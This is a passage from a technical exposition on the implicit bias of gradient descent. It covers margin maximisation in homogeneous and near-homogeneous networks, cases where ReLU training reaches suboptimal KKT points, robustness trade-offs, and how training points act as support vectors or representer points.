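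It follows that the normalised margin of every training point converges, not just the smallest margin, so it makes sense to ask which points end up on the margin. If the network's gradients also change smoothly enough, the gradient of the loss lines up with the weights. Because of this alignment, the result that fully connected linear networks converge to the L2 maximum-margin solution no longer needs the assumption that the support vectors span the space.

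### Nearly homogeneous networks

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break exact homogeneity. Bias terms after the first layer and activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also break it. Ji and Telgarsky left such networks as an open problem. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to many of them.

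They call a network f near-M-homogeneous if there are polynomials p and q of degree at most M, with non-negative coefficients, such that for every training input:

- |∇f · w − M f| ≤ p′(ρ), so Euler's identity can fail, but only by an amount that grows no faster than ρ^(M−1);
- ‖∇f‖ ≤ q′(ρ) and |f| ≤ q(ρ), so the gradient and the output grow no faster than ρ^(M−1) and ρ^M.

M is the smallest number for which this condition holds. Take a linear network whose first layer multiplies the input by a. The second layer multiplies the result by b, and a skip connection adds the first layer's output. At the input 1, the network's output is f = ab + a, so ∇f · w = 2ab + a. This differs from 2f by a, which is at most ρ in absolute value, so the network is near-2-homogeneous.

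As the weights grow, such a network comes to resemble its homogenisation, the limit of f(rw)/r^M as r goes to infinity. In the example, the homogenisation is ab, so the skip connection disappears. Biases after the first layer also disappear, and GELU becomes ReLU. The difference between a network and its homogenisation is at most p_a(ρ), a polynomial of degree at most M − 1 that Cai and colleagues compute from p. In the example, p_a(ρ) = ρ.

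The threshold on the loss is correspondingly stricter. At some moment, E must be below e^(−p_a(ρ)), which Cai and colleagues call strong separability. For a homogeneous network, p_a is zero and the condition is again E < 1. Otherwise, strong separability forces every margin above p_a(ρ), so the homogenisation must also classify every training point correctly. This can fail even when the network fits the data. With a = 2 and b = −0.5, the example network correctly outputs 1 on a point labelled +1, but its homogenisation outputs −1.

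Once gradient flow reaches strong separability, (log(1/E) − p_a(ρ))/ρ^M increases, the loss and the norm follow Lyu and Li's rates with M in place of L, and the direction converges. Under one more condition, the limit is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem for the network's homogenisation, not for the network itself.

If some weights make the homogenisation fit the data, scaling them up achieves strong separability. This does not guarantee that training will reach strong separability, but Cai and colleagues prove that it does for one two-layer network with skip connections, started from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data.

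The extra condition for the KKT result excludes GELU networks. The network's gradient must approach that of its homogenisation, and the homogenisation must be continuously differentiable. The homogenisation of a GELU network is a ReLU network, which has kinks. Ordinary GELU layers also fail the version for finite gradient steps, because their second derivatives exceed its limit. For these networks, the theorems establish that the margin rises and the direction converges under gradient flow, but not that the limit is a KKT point. Networks with squared softplus activations meet the condition, because their homogenisation uses squared ReLU, which is continuously differentiable.

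### Which components the theory covers

Cai and colleagues also give rules for combining layers, so one can check an architecture piece by piece:

| Component | Near-homogeneous? | What happens to it in the homogenisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and convolutional layers, pooling | yes | stays, without biases after the first layer |
| Skip connections | yes | disappear |
| ReLU and leaky ReLU | yes | stay |
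| GELU, Swish, softplus | yes | become ReLU |
| Linear attention, ReLU attention | yes | keep their highest-degree part |
| Batch and layer normalisation | no | – |
| Softmax attention | no | – |

The image classifier VGG-16 is near-16-homogeneous. ResNet and DenseNet, two families of image classifiers with skip connections, qualify only without the batch normalisation they normally use. A standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, contains both normalisation and softmax. Neither meets the definition, because their outputs stay bounded however large the weights become. This corresponds to M = 0, for which the definition has no useful version.

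Even when these results cover a network, its homogenisation may be a poor guide to its behaviour at any realistic training time. In a near-M-homogeneous network, a term one degree below the leading term shrinks relative to it only like 1/ρ, or (log t)^(−1/M). For an 18-layer ResNet without normalisation, squaring the training time reduces that factor by about 4%. The degree is much higher with attention. ReLU attention has degree 4 in its weights and 3 in its input, so by the composition rule, twelve such layers in a row have a degree of about a million in the weights.

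Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks that can include normalisation layers. They call a network quasi-homogeneous if scaling different weights at different rates multiplies its output by a common factor. For example, in a two-layer ReLU network with biases, multiplying the output bias by c² and every other parameter by c multiplies the output by c². If normalisation precedes the last layer, scaling only the last layer's weights and biases is enough.

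For such networks, gradient flow leads to a KKT point of a margin problem that penalises only the fastest-scaling weights. For ResNet-18, these are the weights and biases of the last layer. The theorem assumes that the suitably rescaled weights converge and that the network needs the fastest-scaling weights to separate the data. The second assumption fails, for example, if those weights are just an output bias and the network can separate the data without it. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that training then discards such weights and the same principle holds for the next fastest. Because the margin problem does not penalise the other weights, its solution can lie much closer to the data than the ordinary maximum-margin separator.

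Kunin and colleagues' result also bears on whether a few points determine the classifier. If a network with normalisation is flexible enough to give the training images any last-layer features, then at the global optimum of the margin problem, all images of a class have the same features and the classes are arranged symmetrically. Every training image therefore has the same margin, so all of them are support vectors. The proof covers only the global optimum, which training may not reach.

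### Margin growth in trained networks

Lyu and Li tested their theory in 2019 on a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST digits. They trained it on random batches without momentum and divided the smallest margin by the product of the layers' norms. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin then crept up to about 0.00018 by epoch 10,000. To speed this up, they let the learning rate grow as the loss fell:

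| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.0012 | 99.1% |

The margin rose, as the theorem predicts, by a factor of about 20. It more than doubled between the last two rows, so even at a loss of 10⁻¹²⁰ the network was far from its limit. No practical training run comes near losses this small. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent numbers as small as 10⁻⁸⁸², so Lyu and Li had to rewrite the loss computation to reach that value.

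Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points as the margin grew, but robustness improved. The networks with larger margins withstood larger deliberate changes to both training and test images, although the last row was barely better than the one before it. A larger normalised margin guarantees more distance to the decision boundary only if the output does not also become more sensitive to the input, and that sensitivity can change during training.

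Lyu and Li trained a modified VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and again found that the normalised margin rose. In both experiments, the margin also rose in networks with biases in every layer, for which they had no theorem. Ji and Telgarsky plotted the normalised margins of all CIFAR-10 training images for a homogeneous version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and for an unmodified DenseNet and ResNet. The margins levelled off in both AlexNet and DenseNet, although DenseNet's skip connections, biases and normalisation put it outside the theory. Ji and Telgarsky also used step sizes that grew as the loss fell, and they trained until the loss was 10⁻⁸ or less.

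There is little newer evidence. *Position*, an essay on research methods by Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), still cites Lyu and Li's experiments as an example of margin growth in real networks. Gronich and Vardi (2026) measured margins to compare optimizers, but in networks of two and four layers. None of these networks is close in size to a current language model.

### What a KKT point promises

At a KKT point, the network classifies every training point correctly, and its weights are a non-negative combination of the gradients ∇qₙ of the points that lie exactly on the margin. If the output is smooth in the weights, no small change in the weights' direction raises all of the smallest margins at once, to first order. For ReLU networks, such a change can exist even at a KKT point, because the KKT conditions can be met using any weighted average of the slopes on the two sides of a kink.

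Lyu and Li give another interpretation of the conditions. If we replace each input with the gradient of the network's output at the limiting weights, and treat these gradients as fixed features, the limiting direction is exactly the maximum-margin separator of a linear support vector machine. This optimality holds only for the features that training produced. Other weights would give other features, and perhaps a larger margin.

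Gradient flow can converge to a KKT point that is not optimal. In the earlier two-layer diagonal network with p = (1, 3) and q = (2.5, 0.9), if both weights on the second coordinate start at exactly zero, they stay there. If the other two weights start at 1, the exponential loss is 0.45, which is below the threshold, so this start, though exceptional, satisfies every assumption of Lyu and Li's theorem. Gradient flow then converges to the predictor (1, 0), whose normalised margin is 0.5, while the best possible value is 0.92.

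Ji and Telgarsky prove a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. For two-layer networks with squared ReLU activations and inputs of length at most 1, they show that the margin comes within 4ε of the global maximum. The result assumes that at some point in training, every possible direction is within ε of some hidden neuron's direction, and every hidden neuron is within ε of its own final direction. Covering all directions that finely takes a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the input dimension.

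The KKT conditions also put no useful limit on the number of support vectors. Each gradient ∇qₙ has one dimension per network weight, and there are usually far more weights than training points, so every point can have a positive multiplier. The conditions don't determine which KKT point training will reach, either.

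## Where margin maximisation fails in nonlinear networks

Gradient flow on a small ReLU network can converge to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum of the margin problem. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) proved this in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, using an example with two training points and two hidden neurons. They also identified which kinds of network avoid this failure.

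### A neuron that never switches on

The network is f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + v₂ max(0, w₂·x). The points are now p = (1, 0.25) and q = (−1, 0.25), both labelled +1. Suppose v₁ is initially positive and the first neuron is initially active on both points, meaning that w₁·p and w₁·q are positive. The second neuron is initially inactive on both.

An inactive ReLU neuron outputs zero, and small changes to its weights leave the output at zero. The gradient for w₂ and v₂ is therefore zero, and they keep their starting values. Only the first neuron can fit the two points. The horizontal parts of p and q pull w₁ in opposite directions, and the point with the smaller margin pulls harder, so the horizontal part of w₁ never grows. The vertical part grows without bound, and v₁ grows with it. The second neuron's weights become negligible relative to the first's.

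Rescaled to a smallest margin of 1, the limit is w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, with w₂ and v₂ both zero. Both points have a margin of exactly 1 and a multiplier of 2, so all the KKT conditions hold. But slightly different weights do better:

| | w₁ | v₁ | w₂ | v₂ | Margins of p and q | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of gradient flow | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 8 |
| Nearby weights | (0.05, 1.8) | 2 | (−0.45, 0) | 0.45 | 1 and 1 | 7.64 |
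| Global optimum | (0.96, 0.24) | 0.99 | (−0.96, 0.24) | 0.99 | 1 and 1 | 3.88 |

The nearby weights can be arbitrarily close to the limit and still have a smaller norm. The KKT conditions do not rule out this improvement because they involve only first-order changes. The second neuron contributes v₂(w₂·x) when it is active. If w₂ and v₂ are both zero, changing only one of them leaves the output the same, and changing both by a small amount δ adds only about δ² to the output. But the change also adds only order δ² to the squared norm, so the total norm can fall if the extra output allows the other weights to shrink.

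At the global optimum, each point has its own neuron. Gradient flow reaches this optimum if each neuron starts out active on a different point and both output weights are positive. In both limits, p and q are the support vectors, yet the classifiers differ. At the input (1, −0.1), for example, the first network outputs zero and the second outputs about 0.9. The starting weights therefore matter here too, whereas Refael and colleagues wrote that the support vectors alone can determine a homogeneous network.

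The gap to the optimum can be arbitrarily large. If p and q are (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the limit has a squared norm of 200, while the optimum's stays at about 4. Small changes to the inputs do not remove the failure.

### Which architectures avoid the problem

Vardi and colleagues then asked, for several architectures, whether the KKT point that gradient flow reaches must be an optimum. They assume throughout that the loss falls far enough for the KKT theorem to apply. "May fail" in the table means that the point need not be even a local optimum:

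| Architecture | Extra condition on the limit | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | none | global optimum | may fail |
| Two layers, no shared weights | none | may fail | may fail |
| Two layers, no shared weights | no hidden neuron has only zero input weights | global optimum | may fail |
| Two layers, no shared weights | every hidden neuron gets a non-zero input from every training point | global optimum | local optimum, perhaps not global |
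| Two layers, shared weights | same as above | may fail | may fail |
| Three or more layers, no shared weights, some connections missing | same as above | may fail | may fail |

The positive result for two-layer linear networks comes from a change of variables. Hidden neuron j contributes uⱼ·x, where uⱼ = vⱼwⱼ. In the limit, vⱼ and wⱼ have equal norm, so the squared norm of all the weights is 2Σ‖uⱼ‖. Minimising that sum under the margin constraints is a convex problem in the uⱼ, so its KKT points are global optima. Converting the KKT conditions for the original weights into those for the uⱼ requires dividing by ‖uⱼ‖, so the argument fails if a neuron's weights vanish.

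Training a ReLU network can fail to maximise the margin even if no neuron vanishes. Take the inputs (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all labelled +1, and four neurons, each initially aligned with a different input. In the limit, each neuron's input weights equal its own training point and its output weight is 1, so the squared norm is 8. Moving each neuron's input weights slightly towards the next point clockwise, for example from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.9), keeps all the margins at 1 and lowers the squared norm to 7.28. Before this change, each neuron is at right angles to two of the training points, so its input from them is exactly zero, where the ReLU has its kink. The KKT conditions allow a slope of zero there, which leaves out what the neuron could contribute at those points if it turned towards them.

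Shared weights cause a similar problem. In one example, a convolutional network applies a single filter to two patches of an input, (4, 0.71) and (−4, 0.71). If the filter starts vertical and the two patches have equal output weights, symmetry keeps the filter vertical throughout training. Tilting it towards one patch and raising that patch's output weight would give the same margin with a smaller norm.

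Because training so often fails to solve the full margin problem, Vardi and colleagues also consider a weaker one. They fix every layer but one at its limiting value and ask whether the remaining layer has the smallest norm that satisfies the margin constraints. A linear network's output is linear in the weights of any single layer, so this problem is convex, and every layer is globally optimal at any depth, even with shared weights. Reducing the total norm of a linear network any further therefore requires changing at least two layers at once. In a ReLU network, a layer is locally optimal if its neurons and those in later layers get non-zero inputs from every training point. Without that condition it may not be. In the four-neuron example, changing only the first layer reduces the norm while still satisfying the margin constraints.

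### Infinitely wide networks

The two-neuron network gets stuck because no neuron is active on just one of the points. A wide network with varied starting weights is likely to have such neurons. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, show that in the limit of infinite width, this variety can lead gradient flow to the global maximum margin.

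The network can be described by the distribution of its neurons instead of a list of weights. If a neuron's input and output weights together form a vector of length r, the neuron contributes r² times as much as a neuron of length 1 in the same direction. Any function the network computes is therefore a weighted sum of neurons of length 1. The function's variation norm is the smallest possible total of the coefficients in such a sum, and it plays the role of the squared weight norm. The outputs are linear in this distribution, so maximising the margin for a given variation norm is a convex problem, although the problem in the original weights is not.

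Under gradient flow, a neuron's squared length grows at a relative rate proportional to how much adding a unit neuron in its direction would raise a smoothed version of the margin. Neurons in the directions that raise it most outgrow the rest, and the global optimum puts weight only on such directions. Gradient flow can reach that optimum only if some neurons point in those directions, so the theorem requires the starting neurons to cover every direction. If all the neurons start identical, they remain identical, and the limit is usually not optimal.

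The theorem has several other restrictions:

- It assumes that the normalised distribution of neurons and the relative pulls of the training points converge. Chizat and Bach leave this as an open question.
- It requires activations smoother than the ReLU, such as the squared ReLU. For the ordinary ReLU they have only a partial result, with an extra assumption that they call "arguably too strong".
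- It does not say how many neurons or how much training time a real network needs.

Chizat and Bach also trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on artificial data in which only two coordinates determined the class, out of 15 or more in some runs. Training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer; output-layer training maximises a margin in a different norm. In a two-dimensional run with very large starting weights, the classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution of the network's linear approximation around its starting point, and only later moved to the variation-norm solution. A run stopped in between could therefore appear to have converged to a different margin.

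### Symmetric data and the preference for simple functions

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that leaky ReLU networks of finite width can also reach the global optimum if the data are linearly separable and symmetric. Symmetric means that for every input x, the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. The leaky ReLU is φ(z) = max(z, αz) with α between 0 and 1, so an inactive neuron still passes on a weak signal.

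On such data, every network with the largest normalised margin is a linear classifier. We can replace each neuron in any network with two smaller ones, one with the original signs and one with all its signs reversed. Because the data are symmetric, this does not reduce the normalised margin. The new network is linear, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z. A nonlinear decision boundary therefore cannot give a larger normalised margin than a linear one.

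If the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow finds this linear classifier in three phases:

1. While the weights are close to zero, the network's outputs are too, and every training point pulls equally hard. Each neuron turns towards the average of the training inputs multiplied by their labels, or directly away from it.
2. The neurons now form two groups pointing in opposite directions, so the whole network behaves like one with two neurons.
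3. The two groups turn towards the maximum-margin separator and its opposite.

The proof needs both groups to be non-empty. With m neurons this fails with probability 2^(−(m−1)), which is about 0.2% for ten neurons.

Lyu and colleagues call such results fragile. They show that adding three points to any linearly separable data set can make gradient flow converge to a classifier with a suboptimal margin. Let w* be the unit vector along the original maximum-margin separator, and u a unit vector perpendicular to it. The new points, all labelled +1, are Hw*, εw* + Ku and εw* − Ku, where H and K are large and ε is small.

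Like p and q in the two-neuron example, the last two points lie in nearly opposite directions but share a label. A network could fit them with small weights by giving each its own neuron, but a linear boundary can use only their tiny component along w*. The data point Hw* pulls the average of the data strongly towards w*, so the neurons turn that way early in training. If the starting weights are small enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m) the trained network ends up equivalent to a single leaky ReLU neuron along w*. Its boundary is linear, although a network with a nonlinear boundary could have a larger normalised margin.

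In this example, gradient flow converges to a simple function rather than one with a larger margin. The example also shows that a point far from the boundary can matter. In the limit, Hw* has a huge margin and a multiplier of zero, yet it helps to steer the neurons in the first phase. The theorem does not establish what would happen without Hw*, but we cannot tell from zero multipliers at the end of training which points determined the KKT point early on.

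### A three-point network with an exact answer

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues determined both the limit and the obstacles for their small ReLU network, which has to separate the input 0 from −1 and 1. The network is f(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g, and its weights fall into three main regions:

- If |w| > |b|, each outer point activates exactly one neuron. Every perfect classifier lies in this region.
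- If b ≤ −|w|, no training point activates either neuron. Only g can still change, so training can never leave this region, and the total loss stays above 1.9.
- If b > |w|, all three points activate both neurons, and the output is the same for all of them. Training can move from here into the region of perfect classifiers, but from some starts it doesn't.

If gradient descent with a constant step size stays in the region of perfect classifiers, the direction of (|w|, b, g) converges to that of (2, 0, −1). These are the smallest weights that give all three points a margin of 1, so the limit here is the global optimum. A large step can move the weights into the dead region, but a step size of at most half the starting value of |w| prevents this.

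The limit has b = 0, so the middle point sits at the kink of both neurons. The limit is optimal even though it violates the condition in Vardi and colleagues' table that every neuron gets a non-zero input from every training point. That condition is therefore not necessary for local optimality, though it is sufficient.

The exact result depends on the two neurons sharing one weight w. If they have independent weights, even gradient flow can leave the region of perfect classifiers from some starting points, and the guarantee covers only starting points close to the maximum-margin direction. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with 16 hidden neurons to distinguish the MNIST digits 3 and 5. In 23 of 30 runs, the network fitted the data and then stayed in regions that contain perfect classifiers. In the other seven, every hidden neuron ended up inactive.

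### A large margin need not mean a large distance

In a nonlinear network, a larger normalised margin does not guarantee a larger distance from the data to the decision boundary.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that the two can conflict. They study two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained on m points of length √d in d dimensions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose, for example, that d is 10,000 and there are 1,000 points in each class, all exactly at right angles. Each point then has length 100. We can compare two networks that give every training point a margin of 1:

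| | One neuron per training point | One neuron per class |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 2xⱼ/d, with bias −1 | sum of the class's points, divided by d, with no bias |
| Squared weight norm, with layers balanced | about 4,000 | about 1.3 |
| Change to a training input that flips its class | more than 25 | about 2.2 |

In the first network, each neuron responds only near its own training point, so a small change to an input has little effect. This needs a large bias for every point, which makes the weight norm large. In the second network, all the points of a class share a neuron, so the weight norm is much smaller. But that neuron adds up small contributions from 1,000 directions, and a small change to an input can reduce all of them at once. The second network has a normalised margin about 3,000 times larger than the first, although its boundary is much closer to the data.

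Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that every KKT point has this weakness if the classes are reasonably balanced and m is at most about d/(3(c + 1)), where c is the largest absolute inner product between two training points. A change of order √(d/m) flips the predicted class of any training point. The change is a multiple of the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and it is subtracted from points labelled +1 and added to points labelled −1. Apart from the sign, its direction is the same for every training point and for every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach, whatever the network's width. With about d nearly orthogonal points, the size of the change stays bounded as d grows, even though there are networks that withstand changes proportional to √d.

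The limit on m excludes data sets with more points than input dimensions. The result also holds for larger data sets if few enough points lie exactly on the margin, but it is unclear when a trained network meets that condition. In experiments with far more points than dimensions, the same small change still flipped almost all the predictions.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes the limit on the size of the training set by assuming that the data come in clusters. Each cluster has one label, and only the cluster centres, not the individual points, must be nearly orthogonal. With high probability, a small change in one fixed direction flips the prediction on a new test point. This holds at every KKT point of the margin problem. Again, networks exist that withstand much larger changes.

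The conflict does not arise in every network. In the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, the limiting boundary lies as far from both training points as possible. They also cite Min and Vidal's proof that gradient flow can find robust networks on clustered data when the activation is changed to a polynomial ReLU.

### How much these failures matter

Most of the counterexamples in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* start gradient flow from specially chosen weights. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro say they do not know how likely gradient flow from a random start is to converge to the same points. They add that gradient descent in practice often produces networks without vanished neurons, which makes their positive result for two-layer linear networks more useful.

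The exception is the two-neuron network, where the failure has a small but fixed positive probability under standard random initialisation. If p = (1, 0.25) and q = (−1, 0.25), and the starting weights have random directions and signs, then in about 0.6% of starts one neuron is active on both points with a positive output weight and the other is inactive on both. For the more extreme points (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the limit is much further from the optimum, but this configuration occurs in only about one in 100,000 starts, so worse failures are rarer in this family of examples.

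The robustness results hold for every KKT point, so they do not depend on an unlucky initialisation. They apply only to two-layer networks trained on nearly orthogonal points or clusters.

A suboptimal margin need not harm accuracy. Frei and colleagues prove that on their clustered data every KKT point, optimal or not, classifies new examples well, even in networks with far more weights than training points. The number of training examples needed equals the number of clusters, up to logarithmic factors. No method could manage with substantially fewer, since it must see at least one example from each cluster.

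## What a support vector is in a deep network

Even when gradient flow ends at a KKT point with a suboptimal margin, the stationarity condition expresses the network's weights as a sum over training points:

w = Σ αₙ yₙ ∇f(xₙ; w).

Here f(xₙ; w) is the network's output on the training input xₙ, yₙ is the label and αₙ is the multiplier. The weights are scaled so that the smallest margin is 1. As with a linear classifier, only the support vectors can have positive multipliers.

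### Each point's share of the weights

Taking the inner product of both sides with w gives ‖w‖² on the left. On the right, Euler's identity turns yₙ∇f(xₙ; w)·w into L times the margin of point n, where L is the network's degree of homogeneity. That margin is 1 for every point with a positive multiplier, so

‖w‖² = L Σ αₙ.

Each point's share of the squared norm is therefore its multiplier divided by the sum of all the multipliers. In the two-neuron ReLU network with p = (1, 0.25) and q = (−1, 0.25), L is 2. Both multipliers are 2 at the suboptimal limit, where the squared norm is 8, and 0.97 at the global optimum, where the squared norm is 3.88.

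The output of a fully connected network without biases is also homogeneous of degree 1 in each layer's weights. Repeating the calculation for each layer shows that every layer has a squared norm of Σ αₙ, so a support vector accounts for the same share of the squared norm in every layer.

Predictions split up in the same way. For any input x at which the output is differentiable in the weights,

f(x; w) = (1/L) Σ αₙ yₙ ∇f(xₙ; w)·∇f(x; w).

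A support vector pushes the prediction for x towards its own label if its gradient and the gradient at x point in similar directions, and away from that label if they point in opposing directions.

With several classes, a training point has one multiplier for each wrong class, so a CIFAR-10 image has nine. Each multiplies the gradient of the gap between the correct class's output and that wrong class's output. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the wrong class with the highest output, because that class usually determines how close the point is to the boundary. This simplification comes from *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023).

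Golbari and colleagues note that the shares are unique only if the gradients are linearly independent. This fails in the three-point network of Nguyen and colleagues, which gives the same output at x and −x. The training points 1 and −1 therefore have identical gradients, so the network treats them as duplicates even though the inputs differ. At the limit (2, 0, −1), the middle point has a multiplier of 3 and the outer two have multipliers that add up to 2, but any split between them satisfies the conditions.

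After a finite training time, the KKT conditions hold only approximately. In *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) call w an (ε, δ)-approximate KKT point if every margin is at least 1, w is within ε of the weighted sum, and each point's multiplier αₙ times the amount by which its margin exceeds 1 is at most δ. A point with a margin of 1.5 can therefore have a multiplier as large as 2δ, so anyone who counts support vectors in a real network has to choose a cutoff.

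### Three ways a training point can matter

In a linear classifier, the vectors in the sum are the inputs, which training does not change. In a network, they are gradients at the final weights. A training point with a multiplier of zero may still have influenced those weights during training, and therefore the gradients, so retraining without it can end at a different KKT point.

The two-neuron network can show this if we add a third point, r = (0, 10), also labelled +1. Let the first neuron's input weights start along p and the second's along q, both with length 0.01, and let both output weights start at 0.01. While the outputs are close to zero, the three points have nearly equal coefficients in the gradient, but r is about ten times as long as p or q. It turns both neurons upward until each is active on both p and q. From then on the horizontal pulls of p and q cancel, and both neurons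 end up vertical. Without r, each neuron stays on its own point and training reaches the global optimum:

| Training set | Final neurons | Multipliers | Squared norm | Output at (1, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q and r | both vertical | 2, 2 and 0 | 8 | 0 |
| p and q | one along p, one along q | 0.97 and 0.97 | 3.88 | 0.9 |

In the first run, r ends with a margin of 40, much larger than those of the other two points, but deleting r still changes the trained network. Lyu and colleagues similarly used a distant point to steer the neurons of a leaky ReLU network.

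It helps to separate three things that people mean when they say that a training example matters:

- It has a positive multiplier, so its gradient appears in the sum for the final weights.
- It has leave-one-out influence, so retraining without it gives a different network.
- It affects the path of training, so its gradient moved the weights at some stage.

These properties can come apart, as four points from the examples so far show:

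| Training point | Multiplier in the limit | Effect of deletion on the limit | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = (0.5, 1.5), linear classifier | 0.25 | turns the separator by 27° | keeps pulling throughout |
| x₃ = (3, 3), linear classifier | 0 | none | pulls almost entirely before t = 1 |
| r = (0, 10), two-neuron network | 0 | a different network from the same start | turns both neurons early on |
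| 1, three-point network | anything from 0 to 2 | none, because −1 remains | adds to the pull of −1 |

The last row assumes that retraining also stays among the perfect classifiers.

Under gradient flow, a network's weights equal its starting weights plus the accumulated contributions of each training point, as in a linear classifier. But in a network, each contribution depends on the gradient at the current weights. Early contributions can therefore determine which neurons are active on which points, and thus which gradients dominate later, even though their share of the total shrinks toward zero.

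Melamed and colleagues' definition of successful unlearning, the removal of an example's effect from a trained network, reflects this gap. It requires the altered network to be close to an approximate KKT point for the remaining data, which they describe as a necessary condition for matching a retrained network. For linear classifiers on nearly orthogonal data, they also prove closeness to the maximum-margin separator of the remaining points, because that separator is unique. For two-layer ReLU networks, they prove closeness only to some approximate KKT point.

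### Weight decay gives the same sum

Networks trained with weight decay satisfy a nearly identical equation for a different reason. Suppose training minimises Σ ℓ(qₙ) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where qₙ is the margin of point n, and stops where the gradient is zero. Setting the gradient to zero and solving for w gives

w = Σ cₙ yₙ ∇f(xₙ; w), with cₙ = −ℓ′(qₙ)/λ.

Golbari and colleagues present this derivation and trace it to earlier work, including *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*. For the logistic loss, the coefficient cₙ is 1/(λ(1 + e^qₙ)), which is positive for every training point, including those the network gets wrong. The derivation does not require a homogeneous network, separable data or an exponential-tailed loss. With the squared loss (qₙ − 1)², the sum still holds, but points with a margin qₙ above 1 get negative coefficients.

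For the linear example with x₁, x₂ and x₃, one can solve for the weights under the logistic loss and compute how much of ‖w‖² comes from x₃, which lies well beyond the margin:

| λ | Weights | Share of x₃ in ‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.57, 0.57) | 16% |
| 0.1 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | (2.24, 2.24) | 0.02% |

As λ shrinks, the shares approach those of the hard-margin solution, in line with the theorem of Rosset, Zhu and Hastie. At any fixed λ, every point has a positive coefficient.

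If a trained network's weights are close to a weighted sum of its training gradients, that does not prove that training maximised a margin. It is still informative, because the gradients of a few thousand examples span only a small part of a space with millions of dimensions, and arbitrary weights would not lie in that part. Methods for reconstructing training images from the weights, or for detecting which images a network trained on, can use the sum whether or not training maximised a margin.

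Distinguishing the two explanations requires examining the coefficients. Under weight decay, each point's coefficient is a fixed, smooth function of its margin. At a KKT point of the margin problem, the coefficient is zero for every point beyond the margin and can vary widely among points exactly on it. With logistic loss, small-margin points get the largest coefficients in both cases, so a rough correlation between coefficient and margin does not show which explanation is correct.

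### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, applied the weight-decay argument to the last layer alone. Let hₙ be the features that the earlier layers compute for training point n, and let the last layer multiply them by a matrix W. If training minimises the average loss over N points plus λ‖W‖² and reaches a stationary point, then the output for a new input with features h is

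Wh = Σ aₙ (hₙ·h), with aₙ = −(1/(2λN)) × (the derivative of point n's loss with respect to its outputs).

The vector aₙ has one entry per class. With the cross-entropy loss, each entry is proportional to the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus the predicted probability. A training image therefore raises the score of its own class for inputs with similar features and lowers the scores of other classes. Yeh and colleagues call the product of aₙ and hₙ·h the representer value. They call a training point excitatory if its value is positive and inhibitory if it is negative.

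In one example, a network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. Those four images showed antelopes alongside other animals, but were labeled as the other animal.

Most networks do not have a penalised last layer at an exact stationary point, so Yeh and colleagues also refit the last layer of a finished network. The refit minimises the penalty plus a loss that keeps the new outputs close to the old ones. On CIFAR-10, it took less than a minute for a VGG-16 network, and the correlation between old and new outputs was almost 1. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes the effect on predictions as minimal. However, the refit replaces the label with the old network's prediction as the target, so aₙ now measures how far the penalty moved the prediction for point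 n, rather than how badly the network fits its label.

Yeh and colleagues compared representer values with influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of reweighting a training point without retraining. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of CIFAR-10 images of cars and horses and trained a logistic regression. They found about as many wrong labels by checking points in order of coefficient size as by checking them in order of influence, and correcting them gave higher test accuracy. This is good evidence that the coefficients can find label errors in a linear model with weight decay. The experiment did not test whether the coefficients predict how a deep network changes when it is retrained without a point.

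On separable toy data with a wide margin, the influence functions were exactly zero for every training point, while the representer values identified points near the boundary. The influence functions were also zero for every training point on more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images checked. The loss is almost flat once the network is confident, so a measure based on changes in the loss can vanish even though the weights still have a non-trivial decomposition. The representer sum treats the features as given, so it leaves out how the training points shaped those features.

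### When every point is a support vector

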